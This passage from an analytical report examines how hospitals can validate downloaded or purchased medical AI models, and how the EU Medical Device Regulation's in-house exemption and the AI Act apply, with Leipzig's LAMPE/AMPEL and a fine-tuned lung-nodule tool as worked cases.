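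Accuracy scores alone do not show whether planners can use the outlines. In *Deep Learning for Automated Ventricle and Periventricular Space Segmentation*, a free network and a newly trained one scored similarly on external scans, but clinicians rated the new one significantly higher. The hospital should ask planners to rate the outlines without knowing who or what drew them, and record how long corrections take. Like the company seeking a CE mark, it should also compare the doses from plans based on the network's outlines with those from plans based on the specialists' outlines.

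Software updates and new scanners call for different repeat tests. After an update, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of old scans and compare the new outlines with the stored ones. Rassekh ran TotalSegmentator twice on the same scans and got identical results, so with the same settings and hardware, any difference probably comes from the update. To test a new scanner, the hospital needs new scans and new outlines, perhaps from the first 20 patients, because old scans can't show the scanner's effect.

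Gradual changes are harder to notice. The hospital can track how often planners make large corrections and how often an organ's volume falls outside the normal range. It may also be able to check whether several copies of a network, each trained on a different part of the data, disagree about a scan. In *IMPACT-Seg*, five such copies disagreed about the kidney with the mass, although a single copy's uncertainty estimate stayed low. The hospital could treat such disagreement as a warning and send the scan to a specialist before planning starts.

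### Whether hospitals can afford it

Most hospitals would object that they cannot spare the staff. If two specialists each outline the same 60 scans and each scan takes an hour, they need 120 hours in total, or three weeks of full-time work for one person. Testing 300 scans would take 600 hours. A large university hospital might manage this for one network, but a small hospital with a single radiation oncologist could not.

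Sharing test sets would spread the cost of making them. Xu and colleagues have published their review of TotalSegmentator's test outlines, along with corrected versions of some of them. They judged only 3,002 of the 4,597 outlines reliable enough for their main evaluation, so a shared set needs a lot of checking. Developers may also train on a set once it is public, as the overlap with SAT shows.

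A group of hospitals could avoid this by keeping their test scans private. Each hospital would outline the organs in a few dozen of its scans, run the network on its own computers and share only the scores. Ten hospitals with 30 scans each could test the network on 300 scans. They would first have to agree on how to outline each organ.

Tests without reference outlines take even less work. In *Evaluating Medical Image Segmentation Models Using Augmentation*, researchers made about 1,000 altered copies of 101 scans and checked whether TotalSegmentator's outlines stayed the same. Kidney cyst outlines were both the least consistent and the least accurate. But their average consistency was about 0.6, while their agreement with the reference outlines was below 0.4, so consistency overstated their accuracy.

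A hospital can also run several networks and inspect the scans on which they disagree. Giebeler and colleagues compared six networks this way on 18 scans from four patients and built a free tool for viewing the outlines side by side. This method can miss errors when networks share training data. Four of the six networks sometimes merged neighbouring ribs, and all four had been trained on the TotalSegmentator dataset. In the mirror test, TotalSegmentator and CADS also tended to do badly on the same scans.

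These methods greatly weaken the cost objection, but hospitals still need to outline some of their own scans. A small hospital could combine a shared test with about 20 local scans. With no failures in 20, the true failure rate could still be 14%, so the local scans would reveal only a serious mismatch with the hospital's scanners or outlining habits. The shared test would have to provide evidence of rarer failures. A hospital that cannot outline even 20 scans has little basis for using the network on patients.

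### Judging bought products by the same standard

A hospital still needs to test a CE-marked product on its own scans. Buyers usually cannot see the clinical evidence in the manufacturer's file, so they often have to rely on published studies alone. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked products from 90 vendors. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020.

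Many of these papers provide limited evidence. Of the 421 added since the 2020 review, only 45% were independent of the vendor, 16% followed patients forward in time and 11% used data from more than one country. Most measured accuracy alone. For 31% of the products, at least one paper examined an effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. The search ended in March 2023, so the evidence may have improved since. A product without a paper may also still have good evidence in its confidential file.

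Commercial outlining programs also fail on some patients. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* reports median Dice coefficients for the liver between 0.92 and 0.95, but each program produced outliers in 8–12% of the patients tested. Those rates are similar to the one for the free parotid network, although the two research groups defined a poor result differently.

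Unlike a free network, a vendor's product comes with a contract, a complaints procedure and a manufacturer with legal duties. These help after something has gone wrong, but they do not show whether the product suits a particular hospital's patients. The hospital can use the same scans, outlines and limits to test both a bought program and a downloaded network, so it pays for the specialists' time only once.

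## Leipzig University Hospital: a device made for the hospital's own use

A hospital can use medical software it made itself without a CE mark or a notified body if the hospital meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. Leipzig University Hospital did this in early 2026 with LAMPE, a program that monitors patients' data for signs of kidney injury. It has also published most of the underlying code as AMPEL, an open-source platform that other hospitals can build on. A hospital that builds on AMPEL is an integrator, much like one that downloads a segmentation network.

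### What LAMPE does

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. This damage raises the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. According to *The AMPEL Platform*, the technical account of the software (Twrdik, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), LAMPE calculates a new score whenever the laboratory reports a creatinine value. The score uses up to seven days of data and takes into account whether the patient is receiving vancomycin.

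The score is green, yellow or red. If it is yellow or red, LAMPE e-mails a shared inbox that a team of hospital pharmacists monitors. Ward doctors and nurses don't have to enter anything or open a program.

In its first six months, LAMPE flagged 3,755 anomalies, or about 20 a day. Twrdik and colleagues plan to examine the clinical relevance of these alerts in a separate paper. The count shows that the software runs reliably enough to produce alerts, but it doesn't measure how many were correct or whether they helped any patient.

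The kidney algorithm, the only one in live use on the new LAMPE platform, seems to apply fixed medical rules. The hospital's press release, University of Leipzig Medical Center's *UKL establishes its first in-house AI software as a medical device* (2026), describes LAMPE as "AI-based", but the algorithm's messages refer to the KDIGO criteria, an international definition of acute kidney injury. Under the criteria, a rise in creatinine to 1.5 times the patient's usual level within seven days is enough for stage 1. A patient who goes from 0.8 to 1.3 mg/dl in four days would qualify, and software can calculate this without a trained model.

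The hospital may later add trained models. It plans to add more algorithms from its research in 2027, and it has named early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a future use. Its sepsis model uses patterns in the complete blood count, a routine test. The University of Leipzig Medical Center validated a basic version on data from hospitals in Greifswald and Boston, and says that other sites can train their own versions from it. A hospital that trained its own version would be building on someone else's pre-trained model.

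### Who built it and under what quality system

AMPEL began as a research project in 2018. The team considered forming a company, but the hospital instead created a new department for it, the Department for Clinical AI and Translational Medicine. A hospital subsidiary, MITCenter, provides regulatory expertise.

The department had working software from the research project but wrote the new platform from scratch. *The AMPEL Platform* (Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the regulatory side, explains that this let the team follow the rules for in-house devices throughout development. Many hospitals with a research prototype will face the same choice. They can test old code at any time, but they can't easily reconstruct why its developers designed it that way or which risks those developers considered.

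Article 5(5) requires an "appropriate" quality management system. Leipzig already had one certified to ISO 9001, a standard that any organisation can use. The hospital added templates and procedures for developing medical software, with advice from an institute at the university's medical faculty. It did not seek certification to ISO 13485, the standard for device manufacturers.

Steinbach and colleagues argue that publications often wrongly present ISO 13485 certification as a prerequisite for in-house software, and they cite Lagerburg and colleagues (2025), *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software*, as one example. Steinbach and colleagues believe this supposed requirement leads some hospitals to give up and others to claim that their software isn't a medical device.

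They are right that the MDR does not require the certificate. The main guidance on in-house devices is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (MDCG 2023-1, 2023). The group recommends using the MDR's list of topics for a commercial manufacturer's quality system as a guide, and accepts a system that covers only the departments involved. A hospital that downloads a network can still follow the standard's supplier rules without seeking the certificate, which is useful because ISO 9001 covers suppliers only in general terms.

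### Staying within one legal entity

The same health institution must make and use an in-house device, and may not transfer it to another legal entity. Several hospitals can count as one legal entity if they share an organisation number, a quality system and management. One hospital building can also contain several legal entities. The details depend on national law.

This condition can be awkward for university hospitals. Steinbach and colleagues warn that if the university employs the programmers and the hospital is a separate body, the programmers may have to move to the hospital's payroll. Taking outside advice, as Leipzig did on its quality system, is different from having another organisation make the device. The hospital's position would be less clear if a subsidiary wrote the software.

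The hospital can use its software remotely and send the results to another hospital. In the radiotherapy example, it could outline the organs on a patient's scan and pass the outlines on with the patient's records, but it could not give planners there a login to the software. An app that patients use at home doesn't qualify either, even if the hospital's own doctors read the data.

### Showing that no equivalent device is on the market

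The hospital must justify in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs well enough. This is probably the hardest condition for a hospital with a downloaded network to meet.

Equivalence has technical, biological and clinical aspects. For software, the hospital would mainly compare how the products work, how well they perform, and which patients and users they are meant for. Twrdik and colleagues point out that commercial decision-support products commonly calculate a result only when someone opens the patient's chart, whereas LAMPE responds to new data automatically. This technical difference could matter for a patient whose kidneys are failing overnight, but the hospital would still have to explain why patients need the faster alert.

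The radiotherapy department would have more trouble, since several companies sell CE-marked outlining software. It could not rely on the downloaded network being free, because the Medical Device Coordination Group excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons. It would have a better argument if the commercial products served a group of its patients badly. The guidance gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the available devices are meant for adults. The Montreal clinic's commercial program, whose outlines often cut off the oesophagus in young children, would support a similar argument. But the hospital would also have to show that its own network does better, and TotalSegmentator is also less accurate in children.

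A local test of both products on the same scans could provide this evidence. If the commercial program were just as good, the hospital would have to buy it or go without.

The hospital has to search the market for equivalent products before it first makes the device, and keep checking afterwards. If one appears later, the hospital's earlier use of its own device remains justified, but it should start moving to the CE-marked product once that product meets its patients' needs. A company could therefore displace LAMPE by selling something at least as good, and hospitals should consider this possibility before spending years on development.

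### The remaining conditions

The other conditions concern records, openness and follow-up. The table applies them to a hospital that builds outlining software on a downloaded network.

| Condition in Article 5(5) | What the hospital has to do | Example for a downloaded network |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the authority (d) | Explain and justify the manufacture, modification and use of the device on request | Show the market search and the results of the local test |
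| Public declaration (e) | Publish its name and address, the device's identity and a statement on the safety requirements | List the outlining software and its intended purpose on the hospital's website |
| Documentation (f) | Describe the facility, manufacturing process, design, performance and intended purpose | Record the publisher, the version, the checksum of the weights and the code added around them |
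| Consistent manufacture (g) | Make sure that every device matches the documentation | Install the same weights and settings on every workstation |
| Review of experience (h) | Learn from clinical use and correct faults | Track how often planners correct each organ and investigate sudden changes |

The documentation condition does not require the hospital to have trained the network. The guidance allows in-house devices to contain "research use only" products as components if the finished device meets Article 5(5). The MDR therefore does not bar the hospital from using a model whose publisher disclaims clinical use, although a licence that forbids clinical use would still be a problem.

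The exemption also does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, a term the MDR does not define. Under the guidance, whether manufacture is industrial depends on the volume of production, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. These criteria suit physical products such as bandages better than software, which a hospital can copy at no cost. LAMPE monitors many patients, but the hospital runs only one system. According to the guidance, analysing many samples with a laboratory test does not by itself amount to industrial manufacture, and the same reasoning should apply to software that handles many records.

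Member states can restrict particular types of in-house device or ask for more information, so a hospital also has to check its national rules, including any duty to notify the authority when it starts using the device.

### Safety requirements that still apply

The exemption removes most of the MDR's requirements but not the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I. Every requirement that is relevant to the device applies to the hospital just as it would to a company. For software, these fall into three groups:

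- The hospital needs a risk management system and must keep weighing the device's benefits against its risks, including the risk that staff misuse it.
- The software must perform reliably, and the hospital must develop it according to the state of the art, with attention to information security.
- Users need the instructions and warnings that allow them to work with it safely.

The hospital may state in its public declaration that the device does not fully meet a requirement, as long as it gives a reasoned justification. It cannot skip a requirement just because meeting it is inconvenient. An authority can ask for the evidence, and missing information from the model's publisher would be a poor reason for not testing a risk.

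The hospital does not need a CE mark, a notified body or the MDR's formal procedure for clinical evaluation, but it still needs performance data to support the device's intended purpose. To get that data for a downloaded network, the hospital has to test the network locally. National law determines whether the hospital has to report incidents to an authority.

Steinbach and colleagues value the exemption mainly because it makes research easier. They say a hospital can study an in-house device within its intended purpose without approval from the national device authority. Few decision-support products have been shown to improve patients' health, and a hospital that controls its own software could help produce that evidence. The main risk of the exemption is that nobody independent has checked the hospital's work when the device is first used for a patient.

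### Why publishing the code was a legal risk

Leipzig wanted other hospitals to reuse its work. But a device loses its in-house status if the hospital places it on the market, and Steinbach and colleagues write that the hospital would then have to stop using it. Under the MDR, placing a device on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. An authority could treat a public download as such a supply.

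The ban on transfer creates a second risk. Anyone can download open-source code, so if the code is a device, the hospital has arguably transferred it to every organisation that takes a copy.

Leipzig responded by leaving the module that brings in data out of AMPEL, the published software. LAMPE has this module and two others, which calculate scores and present the results. At Leipzig, this first module copies data from the hospital's SAP record system into a separate database, detects each change there and translates it into AMPEL's own message format. Without such a module, AMPEL receives no patient data and can't produce an alert.

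Everything else is public under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. This includes the kidney algorithm and its validation data, manuals, and examples of completed quality documents. The hospital also paid for a formal legal opinion by Ulrich M. Gassner and published it.

### Three arguments for treating AMPEL as something other than a device

Steinbach and colleagues give three reasons why publishing AMPEL does not place a device on the market. They consider any one of them sufficient.

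Their first argument is that AMPEL has no medical purpose. They say it is an incomplete product for software developers and researchers, who could also use it for something non-medical, such as finding patients for clinical trials. This is the most convincing of their three arguments because the MDR defines a device by its intended purpose, and a hospital that completes the software and decides to use it on patients gives it a medical purpose itself.

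The hospital's descriptions of AMPEL weaken the argument somewhat. Twrdik and colleagues introduce it as a platform for building clinical decision-support systems that meet the MDR, and the hospital promotes it as a way to improve patient safety. The kidney algorithm has an obvious medical use, whatever the rest of the platform is for. An authority might compare the release to a flat-pack device with one part missing. The hospital can answer that supplying the missing part takes real engineering work and that nobody can use the package on a patient without it. I think that answer would probably succeed, but the hospital should keep its publicity for AMPEL separate from that for LAMPE.

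The second argument is that AMPEL isn't software under the device rules. MDCG guidance describes software as instructions that process input data and create output data. Steinbach and colleagues reason that the published code has no input to process, because no device supplies data in AMPEL's unique format.

It is hard to accept that a missing converter takes the code outside the MDR. The code is written to process input, and it does so as soon as someone supplies data in the right format. Many programs need a converter before they can read a hospital's data. Otherwise, a company could avoid the MDR by selling diagnostic software that reads only its own data format and leaving the buyer to write the converter. The definition also comes from non-binding guidance, so a court would be free to look at what the product is for.

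Finally, they argue that the hospital is not engaged in a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's general guide to product rules, this depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Leipzig's research aims and the lack of a price support their argument. The MIT licence is weaker evidence than they suggest, since companies also use it for code they release for business reasons. Offering a permanent download could also count as regular supply.

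Even if the hospital is right on this point, that only means it has not placed a device on the market. The ban on transferring an in-house device to another legal entity does not mention commercial activity, so a non-commercial release could still breach it if AMPEL were a device. The hospital's position therefore depends mainly on the argument about medical purpose, and Steinbach and colleagues cite no decision by a court or authority that confirms that argument.

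The manuals and quality documents are legally safer to share. The Medical Device Coordination Group states in MDCG 2023-1 that a written procedure shared between health institutions is not a device, even if it describes how to make one. A hospital therefore takes little legal risk by publishing a detailed account of how it adapted and tested a network.

### Taking the code to another hospital

A hospital that builds on AMPEL becomes the manufacturer of its own device and has to meet Article 5(5) itself. Leipzig's declaration, market search and local tests do not cover the new device. Steinbach and colleagues write that the hospital can either use AMPEL unchanged as SOUP, a component whose development it did not control, or copy parts of the code and treat them as its own. The table shows what each option means under the software standard IEC 62304.

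| Task | AMPEL as SOUP | Copied code |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Record the exact release and the components it needs | Record where the code came from, then keep a version history |
| Requirements | State what AMPEL has to do in this device | Write requirements for the copied functions as for any other code |
| Design | Describe how AMPEL connects to the rest of the system | Describe the structure of the code itself, in more detail where the risk is higher |
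| Testing | Test that AMPEL meets the stated requirements in this hospital | Test the copied code as well as the finished system |
| Known faults | Review the faults that Leipzig reports | Find and fix faults, and check whether Leipzig's also occur in the copy |
| Changes | Depend on Leipzig's releases | Change anything, then update the documents and tests |

The first way takes less work but allows few changes. It would suit a hospital that wants the same kidney alerts as Leipzig, but one that wants to change how the platform handles messages would have to copy the code. AMPEL is unusually well documented for SOUP, because Leipzig has published many of the design records that SOUP normally lacks.

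Copying works less well for a trained model. A programmer can read copied code, work out what each function does and write the missing documents, but nobody can do that with millions of weights. A hospital that downloaded a network would therefore normally treat it as SOUP, or retrain it and document the new training. Retraining may be realistic for sepsis, because the Leipzig hospital offers a training and validation dataset of more than 2.5 million blood counts (University of Leipzig Medical Center, *Open Source*).

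Steinbach and colleagues say they give other sites a lot of help with the market analysis and code integration, less with site-specific documents and the check for AI Act duties, and little with extending the quality system or with data protection. They give no help with the data-input module, and this could affect safety. If the module drops a creatinine result or attaches it to the wrong hospital stay, LAMPE's algorithm can miss an injury even though its own code is correct. Two hospitals with the same record system may each have to write and test nearly the same module because sharing it would bring the published package closer to a complete device.

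Twrdik and colleagues accept this as the platform's main limitation, but note that custom programming may still have advantages because hospitals' data systems differ so much. They also report that AMPEL keeps all the data it receives in a log that only allows additions. To erase one patient's data, as EU data protection law can require, a hospital currently has to wipe the platform and reload everyone else's.

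A hospital that adopts AMPEL also depends on one department in Leipzig for security updates. That department has good reason to provide them because it uses the software itself, but it has not taken over the adopting hospital's duties. If the updates stopped, the adopting hospital would have to maintain the code itself or stop using its device.

Dresden University Hospital will be an early test of how much time the shared code saves. TU Dresden's *AMPEL* describes a project to transfer the system there, adapt the interfaces and prepare it for use as a medical device. The project will also produce a handbook for other sites. If Dresden needs nearly as long as Leipzig did, the code will have saved less time than its developers hope.

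### In-house devices under the AI Act

LAMPE's kidney algorithm may not be an AI system under the AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If the algorithm just applies the KDIGO criteria, the Act does not cover it, regardless of how the press release describes it, whereas a trained sepsis model would be an AI system.

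In the MDCG's interpretation, such a model would still not be high-risk under Article 6(1) as long as it remained an in-house device.

But that reading concerns only Article 6(1). A system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use appears in Annex III, whether or not a notified body is involved. Two entries are relevant to hospitals:

- Systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare are high-risk.
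- So are systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.

A sepsis model that alerts staff on a ward would probably fall outside both. If the emergency department used the same model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, it would very likely be a triage system. The hospital would then have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system from 2 December 2027, including those on training data, even though it had made the software for its own use. The outlining network would remain outside Annex III because it helps plan treatment for patients the hospital has already accepted.

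The Act has an exception for Annex III systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, and a model that estimates a patient's health risk from personal data would normally do that. A hospital should therefore check the exact use of each algorithm it adds to a platform like LAMPE, and check again if another department wants to use the algorithm.

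Some duties apply to every AI system, whatever its MDR class. The MDCG mentions the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act and the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots, for example. Neither is likely to affect a kidney or sepsis alert.

### Proposed changes to the exemption

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025), a bill to simplify the device rules, would loosen Article 5(5). Health institutions could transfer in-house devices to one another when this served patients' health, and would have less paperwork. For laboratory tests, which have their own regulation, they would no longer have to justify why no equivalent CE-marked product is suitable.

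That duty apparently stays in the MDR, which covers software such as LAMPE. The BioMed Alliance, which represents 34 European medical societies, wants it removed from the MDR too, particularly for software. In its *Medical societies’ position on the MDR/IVDR Revision Proposal* (2026), the Alliance welcomes easier transfer of devices between hospitals because a device developed in one can be valuable to patients in another. It also wants patients to be able to use some in-house devices, such as orthotics, outside the hospital.

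MedTech Europe supports less paperwork for hospitals but wants CE-marked products to remain the default. It argues in *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) that in-house devices lack the assurance of a full conformity assessment, and that companies will invest less in certified products if hospitals can use cheaper in-house ones. Its amendment would restore the requirement to justify in-house laboratory tests.

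Both organisations represent members with an interest in the outcome, since doctors and their hospitals develop in-house devices and companies sell the alternatives. MedTech Europe's stronger point is about assurance. If the justification were no longer required for software, a hospital could replace a certified outlining program with a free network just to save the licence fee, and no outsider would have to check the network first. The BioMed Alliance has a good case for allowing transfer, because the present rules make hospitals rebuild software that another hospital has already tested. Parliament and the member states could allow transfer and still require the justification, which seems to be roughly what the bill would do for software.

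Easier transfer would affect AMPEL because Leipzig could then give Dresden a complete copy of LAMPE, including the data-input module, if the transfer met the new conditions. Leipzig would still have reason to leave the module out of the public release, because companies and private individuals can download that release as well as hospitals. Dresden would have to connect its copy to its own records and test it on its own patients, and the two hospitals would need to agree on who fixes a fault that appears only in Dresden.

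## A hospital that retrains or repurposes a purchased device

When a hospital buys a CE-marked device, the vendor normally keeps the manufacturer's duties. The hospital can take on those duties if it changes the device or uses it for a purpose the vendor did not intend.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that marks possible lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous, on CT scans. The vendor intends it as a second check, to be used after a radiologist has read the scan. After some months, the radiologists find that the tool misses too many nodules in their patients. They could lower its detection threshold, train it further (fine-tune it) on local scans, use it for a different purpose, or feed its scores into a model of their own.

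### When a buyer becomes the manufacturer

Article 16 of the MDR, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), gives the manufacturer's obligations to any person or organisation that does one of three things:

- supplies a device on the market under its own name
- changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service
- modifies such a device so that its compliance with the rules "may be affected"

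Adapting a device for an individual patient does not count if the purpose stays the same. That exception would not cover fine-tuning, because the hospital would use the new weights for all its patients.

Only the first of these triggers requires the hospital to supply the device to someone else, so the other two, read literally, cover a hospital that changes a device and keeps it. But Article 5(5) exempts in-house devices from Article 16. The Medical Device Coordination Group counts modifying an existing device to create a new one as in-house manufacture. It also applies Article 5(5) when a hospital changes the purpose of a CE-marked device for its own use. Article 5(5) therefore applies if the hospital meets the conditions described in the Leipzig case. If it fails any of them, Article 16 applies and the hospital needs its own CE mark.

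A short round of fine-tuning might affect compliance without obviously creating a new device, and the guidance doesn't specify which rule then applies. In-house status still seems the best fit. The vendor's CE mark covers the version the vendor assessed, which the hospital is no longer using, and the only other lawful categories listed in the guidance for a device in use are in-house devices and special cases, such as devices under clinical investigation.

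When the hospital looks for an equivalent device on the market, it also has to rule out the vendor's unmodified tool. It needs a local test showing that the original performs too poorly on its patients, and a reason why competing products would not be adequate either.

### The same change under the AI Act

From 2 August 2028, a hospital can also become a provider under Article 25(1) of the AI Act. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk, this happens if the hospital puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

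Under the MDR, a hospital's own branding matters only if it supplies the device to others. The AI Act has no such limit, so a hospital that puts its logo on the lung tool's start screen could become the provider without changing the software. A contract can allocate the obligations differently, so the hospital should get the vendor's written agreement before adding its logo.

A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the idea to the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If new weights run in the same program, for example, there is little reason to retest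 the login screen.

MDCG 2025-6 treats substantial modification as a concept specific to the AI Act, so the same change needs a separate check under the MDR. The guidance also states that a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer keeps using it. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. The MDCG expects to assess how they apply to medical devices once they are published.

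### What the vendor still has to hand over

Under Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of the modified copy but must cooperate with the new provider. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), spells out what this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

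The vendor can still protect its trade secrets. It can refuse to cooperate entirely if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Schnurr notes that it remains unclear what form this restriction must take, where it must appear, and whether technical safeguards must back it up. The vendor of the lung tool probably cannot use this exception because its tool is already high-risk. The exception suits a company that sells a product such as a general image viewer and doesn't want hospitals to turn it into a diagnostic device.

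A hospital that relies on Article 5(5) may have no right to this help. On the MDCG's reading, in-house devices are not high-risk. The modified lung tool would therefore not *remain* high-risk, so neither Article 25(1) nor the vendor's duty to cooperate would apply. A hospital that did not meet the in-house conditions could demand the vendor's files, but it would also need a notified body.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems could support a different reading, but the MDCG's is more convincing. Under the draft, a manufacturer cannot change its product's classification by choosing a lighter assessment procedure, and one could argue that a hospital shouldn't be able to change it by keeping the product in-house. Article 5(5), however, removes the assessment instead of offering a choice of procedures. Hospitals should still expect more requirements, since the MDCG has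 promised further guidance on in-house AI because of its possible risks.

The table shows the result of each of the four actions, assuming that the hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5).

| Action | Manufacturer afterwards | Documents to make or remake |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a permitted setting | The vendor | A record of the setting, the reason for it and a local check |
| Fine-tune on local scans, outside any vendor plan | The hospital, for its own copy | Market search, public declaration, description of the training scans and method, checksum of the new weights, risk analysis, performance tests and instructions |
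| Use the output for a new purpose | The hospital, for that use | Intended purpose, market search, public declaration, risk analysis, performance tests for the new use, instructions and staff training |
| Feed the output into a second model | The vendor for the tool, the hospital for the second model | A complete in-house file for the second model, including the tool versions it accepts and the tests to repeat after each update |

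### Adjusting a permitted setting

The vendor remains the manufacturer if the hospital keeps the detection threshold within the range the vendor assessed, because the hospital is then using the tool as the vendor intended.

The vendor may not have assessed every option in the settings menu. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool whose users lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's menu. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data, and Schnurr leaves open whether it could be a substantial modification. The hospital should check the instructions for the setting's permitted range and the expected performance at both ends. If the instructions don't include this information, the hospital should ask the vendor before changing anything. Editing a hidden configuration file to go beyond the permitted range would be a modification.

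### Fine-tuning and change plans agreed in advance

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the vendor's test results no longer apply to the tool the hospital is using. The hospital becomes the manufacturer of its copy unless the vendor has planned for local training.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a medical software book from the regulatory professionals' body RAPS, explains how such a plan works. The vendor sets boundaries for what may change and a protocol for changing it. In the chapter's example, a hospital that uses a sepsis prediction tool begins recording two more blood values, procalcitonin and IL-6, which the vendor has already shown to be valid inputs. The hospital can train its local copy on them by following the protocol, and the vendor remains responsible.

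A user may also deliberately go outside the boundaries, ignore the protocol or build the device into a new one. RAPS regards this as misuse of the original device and assigns the manufacturer's responsibilities to whoever made the change. In its example, a hospital takes software that reads the curves of PCR tests for plant, animal or human samples and trains it further until it is especially good at reading tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. The new claim is narrower, but the change is still significant because users will expect a specialised tool to perform better. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tuned the lung tool for former cancer patients would have to show that it works well for them in particular.

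The chapter also states that a hospital must carry out a new conformity assessment after a significant change to an in-house device. Here, "conformity assessment" can only mean the hospital's own check against the safety requirements.

EU law partly recognises change plans. Under MDCG 2025-6, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification, or a change to the certified device under the MDR, if the vendor specified it in the technical documentation and the initial conformity assessment covered it. The plan must include the expected performance at the start and a way to validate and manage later changes. A line in the manual such as "customers may retrain the model" would not be enough.

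The guidance mentions only systems that continue to learn, which may not describe a tool that a hospital retrains once. But the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification leaves out any change that the initial assessment foresaw, so a planned one-off retraining should be treated the same way. More detailed EU guidance will probably build on work by the international forum of device regulators. (The United States already has a formal procedure for such plans.)

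### A lung-nodule tool fine-tuned on 500 scans

Suppose the vendor has no change plan but supplies the weights, and the hospital fine-tunes the tool on 500 of its own scans. Sensitivity (here, the share of patients with nodules whose scans the tool marks) rises from 80% to 92%. Specificity (the share of patients without nodules whose scans it leaves unmarked) falls from 90% to 86%. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 patients in a chest clinic, 300 of whom have nodules, and to 1,000 in a screening programme, 50 of whom do.

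| Patients | Version | Nodule patients missed | False alarms | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest clinic | Vendor's | 60 | 70 | 87.0% |
| Chest clinic | Fine-tuned | 24 | 98 | 87.8% |
| Screening | Vendor's | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Screening | Fine-tuned | 4 | 133 | 86.3% |

In the chest clinic, the fine-tuned tool is more accurate on average and misses far fewer patients. The radiologists may well be right to prefer it, but the hospital is still its manufacturer.

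One reason is that the average does not show the change in the kind of harm. A false alarm can lead to more scans or to a biopsy, in which the needle may puncture the lung. The vendor weighed missed nodules against false alarms for the original tool, but nobody has yet done so for the new one. The European Commission's draft guidelines count both false negatives and false positives as malfunctions, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in the other. In the screening programme, the hospital would find six more patients with nodules but would also raise 38 more false alarms, and overall accuracy would fall.

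Article 16 of the MDR applies if a change may affect the device's compliance, which is true as soon as the hospital changes the weights, before anyone has measured the result. Even if sensitivity and specificity had both improved, the hospital would know this only from its own test. The vendor did not choose the 500 scans, has not seen the new weights and can't monitor how they perform.

The hospital's test may also be less conclusive than it looks. Suppose the hospital sets aside another 100 scans, 30 of them with nodules, and the fine-tuned tool finds the nodules in 28 of those 30. Its sensitivity is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes the original 80%. Running both versions on the same scans would give a clearer comparison.

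Lowering the detection threshold might have produced similar figures to fine-tuning. If the vendor had tested that threshold before selling the tool, the vendor would still be the manufacturer. Responsibility depends on who assessed the change, so two changes with the same effect on patients can leave different parties responsible.

### Using the output for a new purpose

A hospital can become the manufacturer without changing any software. Suppose it is short of radiologists and decides that they will no longer read scans the tool leaves unmarked. In the screening programme, the vendor's version leaves 865 of 1,000 scans unmarked, and ten of those patients have nodules. Radiologists could still find these nodules when they read every scan first, but under the new policy nobody would read those ten patients' scans.

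The vendor intended the tool as a second check, so the hospital changes its purpose by using it to rule out disease. Article 16 applies to a change of purpose even if compliance is unaffected. Under the AI Act, changing the assessed purpose of a high-risk system is also a substantial modification, but on the MDCG's reading, the hospital's in-house status would again exempt it from the high-risk rules.

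The Medical Device Coordination Group distinguishes between a hospital and an individual professional. If one radiologist skips unmarked scans on a busy night, that is use outside the device's purpose, and national law governs it. If a written hospital policy tells staff to do the same, Article 5(5) applies. It's less clear what happens when the habit spreads through a department and managers know about it but never approve it. Schnurr raises a similar problem with general-purpose AI systems that staff gradually start using for high-risk tasks, and wants official guidance on it. A hospital could avoid the uncertainty by checking how staff use the tool, then either stopping the new use or documenting it.

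### Feeding the output into a second model

The hospital might instead build a model that combines the tool's score with the patient's age and smoking history to decide how soon to repeat the scan. This model has a medical purpose, so it is a device and the hospital is its manufacturer. The vendor remains the manufacturer of the lung tool as long as radiologists also keep using it as intended.

When one model relies on another's output, the main risk is that an update to the first can make the second perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one vendor's system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a different vendor's ward alarm uses that estimate to set its thresholds. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, under a change plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm may still get worse, because its maker validated it on the old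 scores. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system.

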